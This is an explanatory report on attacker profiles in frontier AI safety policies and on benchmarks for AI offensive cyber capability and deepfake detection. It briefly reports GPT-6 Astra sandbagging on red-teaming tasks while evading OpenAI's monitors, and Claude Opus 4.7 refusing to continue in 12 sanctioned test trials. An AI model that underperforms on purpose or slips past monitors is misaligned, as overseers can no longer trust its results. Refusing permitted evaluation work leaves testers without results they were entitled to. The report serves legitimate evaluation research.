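Many developers publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities that would make them add safeguards. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twenty companies have promised to publish one and twelve have done so. Zhang copied every description of an attacker from the policies of twelve developers as they stood on April 21, 2026.

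Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, gives the fullest description of an intruder. It worries about a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" with three months and $1 million of computing. An evaluator could build a test around that description because it gives a skill level, a deadline and a budget. Amazon refers to "a moderately skilled actor" and adds that this might mean undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft writes of a "low-skilled actor" without saying what counts as low skill. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

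Some companies describe the malicious user more specifically for some dangers than for others. Anthropic describes several kinds of people who might build a chemical or biological weapon, including those with "basic technical backgrounds", but Zhang found that its policy describes no attacker for intrusion. For intrusion, Meta gives evaluators only a standard of comparison, which is work that would take "human expert teams one month or more".

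A company's testers may have a particular attacker in mind even if the company hasn't described one. They may have put the details in a report on a particular model or kept them private. But without a description, outsiders cannot check whether a test was realistic. Microsoft, for instance, wants its testers to allow for the resources "available to actors", which nobody can verify without knowing which actors it means. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflect an attacker's time and money. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not described attackers in public, although they have the most reason to, because they cannot recall a model or monitor its users after release.

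The survey is already a little dated. Zhang used version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, but *Published company policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluator METR, now lists version 3.4. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that Zhang did not survey, has a tier for models that give substantial help with cyber operations to "small organizations", but it doesn't specify how small these organizations are or what they already know.

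### RAND's five tiers

Security specialists have a simpler alternative, a single scale of attackers that the American research organisation RAND published in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses it. Each tier has rough upper limits on the number of people, the amount of time and the budget.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Who this includes |
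|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, and insiders |
| 4 | A hundred, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
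| 5 | A thousand, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND designed the scale to help AI companies decide how well to guard their models against theft, so it describes what attackers can already do, not what a model would add, which makes it a convenient baseline. If a test showed that one person with a few days and $1,000 could use a model to carry out an operation that used to take ten professionals several months, a defender would learn more from that result than from a percentage.

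Every tier includes the abilities of those below it, so the scale can't describe an attacker with a lot of money but little expertise. It also describes insiders poorly. A disgruntled employee may have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but much better access, and RAND puts both in the third tier because defending against either takes about the same investment. Zhang's separate attributes can describe the employee more exactly, but the six attributes allow 12,500 different profiles. An evaluator can test only a handful of these, while covering all five tiers is at least conceivable.

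RAND also doesn't separate complete beginners from hobbyist hackers, because its lowest tier covers everyone up to people with limited professional expertise. Beginners matter a great deal in malicious use of AI, because a model may supply the skill they lack, and they matter even more for deepfakes.

### The missing deepfake maker

Zhang limited the taxonomy to intrusion and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it is also worth applying to someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate or a former partner. This person types a request into an ordinary app, works alone on a phone, spends little or nothing and finishes within the day. They would be in the lowest tier for every attribute, and in the first tier on RAND's scale. They can still do serious harm, even though such a low rating would normally be reassuring in computer security.

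A former partner is dangerous mostly because of their relationship to the victim. They may have private photographs or voice recordings, and they know which people the victim would least want to see a fake. They also have a motive to hurt this particular person. Zhang's six attributes do not include motive or closeness to a victim. The Threat Agent Library, an older scheme for classifying cyber attackers, comes closer to covering them. *Threat Actor Type Inference and Characterization within Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2021) lists the library's 21 types of attacker and its eight attributes, which include motivation, access and objectives. An evaluator could borrow those attributes for deepfakes, though "access" would have to include access to the victim's pictures and social circle as well as to a computer system.

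To test what this user could do, the tester would need only the consumer product with its normal safeguards on, one or two photographs of a consenting adult, and a few minutes of plain requests. A specialist who spent a week trying to get around the same safeguards would learn something about the product's limits but little about what a teenager could do with it in an afternoon.

The formula for repeated attempts fits making a deepfake better than it fits most break-ins. Somebody generating images at home can discard the bad ones, try again, and see for themselves when one is good enough. Failed attempts have almost no consequences unless the service starts refusing requests or suspends the account. Failure matters much more when a deepfake is used in a live fraud, because an employee who notices something odd in a cloned voice may hang up and warn colleagues, making the next call less likely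 to work.

Organised fraudsters fit Zhang's scheme reasonably well. They differ in money, patience and numbers, and prior knowledge could mean knowing how companies approve payments. People who sell sexual deepfakes also have budgets and may work for months. An evaluator of a voice cloner or an image generator would therefore need several profiles, including the former partner.

Developers' policies do not fill this gap, partly because they deal with much larger disasters. OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It has a category for manipulating the public, including election interference, but no tier for deepfakes of private individuals. Neither Zhang nor RAND offers a ready-made profile of a user who makes such deepfakes, so evaluators currently have to write their own.

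### Attackers nobody expected

One objection to writing profiles is that they become outdated. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". An evaluator who had ruled out such attacks because the assumed attacker was unskilled would have to start again. Anthropic's study of banned accounts, described in the previous section, also found technical skill to be a weak guide to risk. Zhang anticipated part of this problem by splitting the first week of the time scale into two tiers, because AI may shorten an attacker's preparation.

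A profile can also describe the wrong person. Some American analysts worried that encryption would help the Soviets, but criminals turned out to be the threat. A careful profile of a Soviet spy would have taught the analysts little about those criminals.

Evaluators always assume some kind of attacker, and their results are harder to interpret later if they don't write those assumptions down. If a report states that the test allowed three attempts and no autonomous tools, a reader a year later can see that it no longer reflects what attackers have. Without that information, the old score may still reassure people. Zhang adds that two laboratories with different unstated attackers may appear to measure the same risk while each starts from "a different zero". Zhang compares them to the agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record. Six of these agencies chose their criteria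 separately, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

This addresses the worry about stale profiles well, but only partly addresses the worry about unexpected users. A published profile lets outsiders point out who is missing, but it may also narrow what the testers look for. Zhang wants evaluators to register their profiles before they see any results, as medical researchers register trials, so that they cannot choose a convenient attacker afterwards. That is sensible for the main test, but evaluators would also be wise to keep some of the budget for red-teamers with no assigned profile, and to repeat the main test with one attribute changed, such as by giving the five criminals an employee's login.

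Skill may come to matter less in these profiles as models carry out more of an attack themselves. The highest of OpenAI's three tiers for cyber attacks covers models that can find and exploit serious flaws without human intervention. Someone still has to choose the victim and obtain the model and the computing power to run it, so a profile for such a system would have to concentrate on motive, money and access.

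## Testing how well a model can break into computer systems

Once evaluators have described an attacker, they test what the model would add to that attacker's abilities. The four main kinds of test are questions about hacking, capture-the-flag tasks, exploitation of flaws in real software, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can safely attempt a whole attack. Each kind covers more of an attack than the one before. The model usually works alone, so the tests represent the attacker only through settings such as the budget and the hints.

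Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can break into computer systems. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it made its tests harder because models kept improving, moving from "chat-based probing" to capture-the-flag tasks and then to simulated multi-step attacks. Two years before that evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

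### Knowledge questions

In the simplest test, the evaluator asks the model questions about security and marks the answers against a key or has a specialist judge them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 100 prompts for chat assistants were such a test. NL2Bash is slightly more practical and has the model turn plain-language instructions into commands that a computer can run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes it among the roughly fifteen benchmarks reviewed in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

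A high score on a question-and-answer test shows that a model could explain a subject or give a user a correct command. It doesn't show that the model could carry out an attack, because the test never requires it to deal with a system that behaves unexpectedly. Once all the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, the test no longer distinguishes between them, even though they may perform very differently when given a computer to work on. Evaluators can still use such questions as a quick check on whether a weak model is worth testing further.

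### Capture-the-flag tasks

For a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator gives the model a target with a planted weakness, some security tools and a limit on how much text it may process. Scoring is easy, because the model either returns the hidden string or doesn't. AISI has 96 such tasks and uses 70 for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 by the experience a person would typically need to solve them.

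| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience, like a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, solved 73% of expert tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well, scoring 71.4% on the hardest tasks against 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. These small differences, including the one between the two Mythos figures, mean little. If a suite has eight expert tasks and a model tries each five times, one more success raises its score by 2.5 percentage points.

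Each task behind the 73% isolates one skill, and the designers made sure that there was a weakness to find. A ten-year veteran also has to decide where to look and when to give up, so the 73% doesn't show that Mythos gives its user most of what one could do. But a model with the skill can be much faster than a person. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

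In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use capture-the-flag scores as a proxy for uplift, reasoning that each puzzle corresponds to a skill an attacker needs. No attacker takes part in the tests, so the scores suggest which skills a model could give someone, but not whether that person would get further with its help. The researchers tested models available by the end of January 2026 on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four competitions. The models solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning. But in the spring, Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score on Cybench.

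Cybench's puzzles are no longer informative because the best models all score near the top. AISI had other reasons for moving on from such puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that capture-the-flag tasks are unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders who monitor a network.

### Exploiting flaws in real software

Evaluators also test models on flaws that programmers accidentally left in real software. Epoch AI distinguishes discovery, which means finding a flaw, from exploit development, which means using a known flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. An attacker needs both abilities, but most benchmarks describe the flaw to the model and test exploit development.

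| Benchmark | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws, with descriptions | The program crashes, but a repaired version of it doesn't |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws (OpenAI uses 34 and withholds the descriptions) | Any one of eight harmful results |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, with descriptions and the usual protections on | Partial credit for each of 16 abilities gained, and full marks for running code of the model's choice |
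| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, with descriptions but the usual protections off | Running code of the model's choice by means of the described flaw |
| SCONE-Bench | The code of 405 smart contracts, programs that handle cryptocurrency, which thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025 | An exploit in at least one of eight attempts |

Scoring these tests takes more care than checking for a hidden string. A model may crash a program through a different flaw from the one it was given, so CyberGym's testers also try the attack on a version with the given flaw repaired. Epoch AI suspects that some models lose marks for using other flaws because the instructions don't make clear that this isn't allowed. The highest possible score can also be uncertain. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of exploit that the test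 requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks. A raw score of 50% then becomes 77%.

A high score on most of these tests means that the model can exploit a flaw that somebody has already described. This would help an attacker who reads public notices of new flaws and targets organisations that have not yet installed the fix. The score is a weaker measure of the danger from an attacker who needs a flaw that nobody else knows about.

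These benchmarks also quickly become too easy. In June 2026, Epoch AI named ExploitBench among the new tests that still left room for improvement. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September, and Mathrubhumi reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

A harder set, FrontierCyber, has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the test can still measure improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are evidently a rough guide to what a model will find difficult. The same may be true of AISI's levels, which are based on human experience.

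### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached a different conclusion about each ability.

For exploit development, Epoch AI combined roughly fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI still considers Mythos Preview much better. It found two reasons why others had seen little difference. Some had used scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and scores on several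 of the benchmarks were already near the maximum, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

The index combines results that evaluators counted in different ways. AISI averages the results of single attempts at its tasks, while OpenAI counts a cyber range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would average 10% by AISI's method but have an 81% chance of passing by OpenAI's. This difference affects comparisons between two benchmarks more than trends on one.

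Epoch AI could not find a benchmark that still separated the best models at discovering flaws in source code, so it examined what happened when companies used Mythos Preview on their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may partly reflect spending, because Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running it.

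Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly tried several AI scanners before. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is only one program, and even an excellent model would find little if few flaws were left. A cleaner test would give an old and a new model the same unexamined code and the same budget.

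Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This would save defenders many hours of checking and presumably save attackers time too, but a benchmark that counts only the flaws found would not measure the time saved.

### Cyber ranges and The Last Ones

In a cyber range, the evaluator puts the model on a simulated network and gives it a goal, such as taking control of the main systems. The model has to plan the attack, link many steps and recover when something fails. The evaluator can record whether the model reached the goal and how far it got. A good result supports the conclusion that the model can carry out a whole attack on a network of that kind, which is a stronger conclusion than a set of puzzles can support.

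AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

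Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model finishes such a long sequence. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of completing each step and cannot retry a failed one. It would complete all 32 steps about 27% of the time, compared with about 52% if its chance at each step were 98%. Real models can retry, so this is only a rough picture, but it shows that a model can complete twice as many runs without being twice as capable.

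Within weeks, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

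From the April result, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders and little of the protective software common in companies, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It also expected ranges like The Last Ones to become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

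### Budgets, surrounding software and failed runs

AISI limits each run on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. A graph reproduced by The Decoder shows that older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber improve steeply after the first million tokens. A test that stopped at a million tokens would have made old and new models look much more alike than they are.

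A larger token budget may not cost an attacker much. AISI puts the price of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Developers also need to account for the token limit when they compare scores over time. For example, AISI's published results on its capture-the-flag tasks use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the two lower levels and up to 50 million for the two higher levels.

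The software around a model, often called its scaffolding, also affects the score. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and may help the model keep track of a long task. Evaluators can also prompt a model to continue when it stops too soon. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI used the better of the results with and without these prompts. A published score therefore reflects the model together with its software and instructions, and a malicious user may have better or worse software than the evaluator.

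This is one reason a failed run proves little. The model may lack the security skill, or it may have the skill but lose track of a long plan. AISI could not tell which problem stopped GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones for 11 steps and then stalled. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network when it failed Cooling Tower in April, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

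A model that can do a task may still fail it repeatedly, through bad luck or because it isn't trying. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety research and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An evaluator who sees a surprisingly low score should read the record of what the model did before concluding that it can't do the task.

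### AgentCyberRange

AISI keeps its ranges private, but *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an open alternative that other researchers can run. One part has 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, some of them previously unknown and some added by the researchers. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, where the model starts from an entry point and tries to take over as much as it can. Only 43 of these machines are on the intended attack path. The rest are decoys, because most machines in a real network are also useless to an intruder.

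The researchers vary how much information they give the model at the start. With the least help, it gets only the address of the web application or the network's entry point. At the next level, they tell it which pages have flaws or how the network is laid out. At the highest level, they give it the type of each flaw or specific hints about the weaknesses. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had the best results. With the least help, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%, respectively.

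The hints follow Zhang's suggestion to supply what the attacker already knows, so the higher scores are the better estimate for someone who has already scouted the target. Most of the web failures came from not exploring far enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away, and a user who knew the application could help a model explore further.

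Results varied a lot between runs. Over three attempts at the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws but found only 17 of them in more than one attempt, so a single run would have missed much of what it could do. The scoring also left out some real successes, because models got credit only for exploiting flaws on the researchers' list. Some models found genuine flaws that were not on it, including previously unknown ones in popular projects.

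Several of the networks are defended. Some have software that blocks suspicious programs, some have fake services set up to catch intruders, and some have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. The models could often adapt when the software blocked them, but they repeatedly set off the fake services and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The test also gives some idea of how a defender might notice a model, which The Last Ones could not show.

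However, the scores are hard to apply to a patient attacker because the model had at most 500 steps and two hours for each network. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused to continue in 12 of the network trials. The researchers excluded those trials from its score, so the published figure covers only the trials in which it did not refuse. Later results from AISI suggest how much the two-hour limit could matter.

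### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the model to find, and it followed many standard defensive practices. The model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without login credentials or human help.

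AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. The times and costs in the table come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

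A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in the testing equipment. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That is more than twice AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit. The two ranges are different, so nobody can say how the Astra models would score on AgentCyberRange, but a two-hour limit on Zero Energy would have produced 23 failures.

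GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row show that it did not succeed by luck, but they do not prove that it always succeeds. A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

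Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against comparing the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building and securing the network. The published comparison includes no human team trying to break in under the same conditions, so the result does not show how much faster the model is than people.

### The conditions behind the result

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The result therefore shows what the model can do without those safeguards rather than what the public would get from the released product, which OpenAI launched with tighter controls on risky security requests.

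The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI investigated warnings or tried to remove the intruder. This is a large omission, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours and a security team might have stopped it. The lack of defenders makes the test less realistic for a bank than for a small firm with nobody to respond at night. AISI also did not test whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or cause real damage.

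A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore much better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in from outside. In a real attack, an employee tricked by a cloned voice could provide that foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

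The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so a real company's network could be easier or harder to break into. A smaller network offers fewer ways in, and without users the model has nobody to deceive, but it also has less to search. Most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins, so AISI considers a network entirely on a company's own premises unusual today.

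Zorz also notes that AISI turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well with the simulation, and that the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. Both conditions may have made the task easier. The goal was also narrow, since taking administrative control is not the same as finding and removing valuable research. But the models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder because they could not look anything up.

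### Why AISI calls it a floor

Despite these conditions, AISI says the results are "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do in this kind of test, Thesis9 reports. The two Astra models solved the range in every completed run, so the test could not measure how much harder a network they could have handled. Better surrounding software, a larger budget or a person steering the models might also have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

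AISI's result is a minimum for the models' ability under its test conditions, but people can easily mistake it for a minimum for the danger everywhere. An attack on a real company could succeed much less than 100% of the time if defenders were present and safeguards were on.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero is weak evidence that it is safe, since, as AISI notes, it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The contrast with the Astra models is still strong evidence that they are better at this task. The result does not show how OpenAI compares with other developers, because AISI has not yet published results for their models on Zero Energy.

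Still, models have clearly improved since April, when Mythos Preview finished a weakly defended range with a planted route in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models could reliably solve Zero Energy, a hardened range without such a route. AISI can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is, but it had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is addressed to all organisations. OpenAI gave both Astra models its highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical", and AISI considers the results consistent with that rating.

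As a rough comparison with the attackers in the previous section, a median run by either Astra model fits within the money and time of RAND's lowest tier, one person with several days and up to $1,000. But that person would also need a model without its safeguards, a foothold in the victim's network and suitable software to run the attack. AISI supplied all three, and its cost of running the model does not include what a criminal would spend to get them.

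### The expensive stages of an attack

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating cyber capabilities addresses cost more directly. It helps evaluators identify which expensive stages of an attack AI might make cheaper, so they can concentrate their tests on those stages instead of giving every skill the same weight.

Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 100 hours, of which one stage takes 60 and four others take 10 each. A model that performs one of the short stages perfectly saves at most 10 hours, while a model that halves the work of the long stage saves 30. The first model would still score higher on a benchmark that counts completed stages. The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones has the same weakness, since it counts each of the 32 steps equally, however long it would take a person.

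The stage of an attack that takes the most effort depends on the attacker. A beginner may find it hard to write an exploit, while an experienced group may spend most of its time searching a large network. The framework therefore works best with a profile of the attacker rather than a single list of demanding stages for everyone. It also needs regular updates, because the next model may make a demanding stage easy.

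Zero Energy is an example of how an attacker's costs could shift. If a model can take over a network for a few hundred dollars once it is inside, the work inside the network may no longer limit an attacker. The expensive stages may instead be getting the foothold, avoiding the defenders and making money from the stolen data. AISI's test included none of these stages, and a model may help much less with some of them than with taking over the network.

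## Testing how convincing synthetic media is and whether it is detected

Evaluators can't score a deepfake automatically the way AISI could score an attack on a cyber range, where a model either took control of the network or didn't. A deepfake works if the people who see or hear it react as its maker wants. That is hard to measure directly, so evaluators usually measure something close to it. A likeness test measures how closely a generated face or voice resembles a particular person. In a human detection test, people try to tell real clips from fake ones. A detector test measures how well a detector, which is software that estimates whether a piece of media is synthetic, does the same task.

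The same fake can get very different results on tests of realism and likeness. A crude face swap may look fake to everyone and still be recognisable as a particular classmate. A generated portrait of someone who doesn't exist has no likeness to measure, but it may fool every viewer, which is enough for use in a fake dating profile.

### Measuring likeness

A face-recognition program converts a photograph into a long list of numbers, and its designers train it to give similar lists to photographs of the same person. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It ranges from −1 to 1, and identical lists score 1. Voice-recognition programs work similarly. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of program to compare its test items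 with one another. An evaluator could use the same scores to compare a clone with the original.

A voice clone's similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used voice software to match each of 220 speakers with the other speaker who sounded most like them. These pairs of different people had an average similarity of 0.6, so a clone that scored 0.6 against its original would be no closer than a stranger with a similar voice.

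Barrington and colleagues then tested whether people hear a cloned voice as the original speaker's. They cloned the voices of all 220 speakers with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using two recordings of each speaker. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who said whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" for 83.3% of the pairs that combined a real clip with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for two different people with similar voices. The 80% figure that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from this study.

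The listeners had no warning that some voices might be AI, which makes this test more like an ordinary phone call than most tests are. But they had never met the speakers, so the test can't show whether knowing a voice makes a fake easier or harder to detect. An employee who talks to the boss every day might notice a wrong rhythm, or might recognise the voice at once and stop listening critically.

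### Hits, false alarms and bias

Suppose a volunteer judges 100 real clips and 100 fake ones. They correctly identify 60 of the fakes, which researchers call hits, and mistake 50 of the real clips for fakes, which researchers call false alarms. With 60 fakes and 50 real clips judged correctly, their accuracy is 110 out of 200, or 55%.

A second volunteer, who rarely suspects anything, catches only 20 fakes and raises 10 false alarms. This volunteer also scores 55%, having judged 20 fakes and 90 real clips correctly. The two volunteers differ in bias, a tendency to prefer one answer. If both answered phones at a bank, the first would catch three times as many cloned voices but would also distrust half of the genuine customers.

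Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates ability from bias. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

- sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who can't tell real from fake has as high a rate of false alarms as of hits, and their d′ is 0. The first volunteer has a d′ of 0.25 and the second 0.44. The second is somewhat better at telling the clips apart, although their accuracy is identical.

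The sign of c depends on whether the researchers count the fakes or the real items as the signal. The formulas above count the fakes, so a positive c means a reluctance to call things fake. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. Ivory and colleagues count the real items as the signal, so in their results a negative c means that people lean towards "real".

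### What people can tell

The best-known summary of this research, *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants. Overall accuracy was 55.5%, according to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which is almost the same as in the example. People did best on audio, at 62%. The average combines fakes of many ages and qualities, so it is a poor guide to how well people will detect fakes from any particular generator.

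More recent studies have mostly found somewhat higher accuracy. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners whether single voice clips were real or AI-generated, and Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgements of voices from 1,768 players of an online game. Ivory and colleagues tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on voices and still faces, letting them hear or see each item only once.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated video clips. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent video clips of one person speaking, as in an interview or an official statement. The table gives both rates for each study, some calculated from the published figures.

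| Study | Material | Fakes caught | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices from 138 systems | 71.2% | 35.9% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voice clones | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Still faces | 57.3% | 26.4% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video on varied subjects | 57% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video of one speaker | 52.6% | 24.0% |

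Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study had some ability to tell fake clips from real ones. They called 52.6% of the fakes fake but only 24% of the real clips, which gives a d′ of about 0.77. People tossing a coin would call half of each group fake. The paper's description of 52.6% as near chance and its subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", are therefore overstated. The subtitle does fit one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a still picture, whose clips participants called fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as real clips. But they caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0, so the average depends heavily on which generators the researchers include.

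Evaluators can't safely generalise about methods of generation either. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people caught 79% of videos animated from a still picture but only 43% of those generated from a written description. Shykula and colleagues found the reverse for two of the three generators they tested with both methods. The method matters for deepfakes because a still picture can be a photograph of a real person. An evaluator would have to test the particular generator, with the kind of scene a malicious user would want.

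Müller and Choong's main finding is that listeners mistook real speech for fake more often in 2026 than in 2021. In a similar game in 2021, listeners caught 72.9% of the fakes and called 27.3% of the real recordings fake. By 2026 they caught about the same share of fakes but called 35.9% of the real recordings fake. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis.

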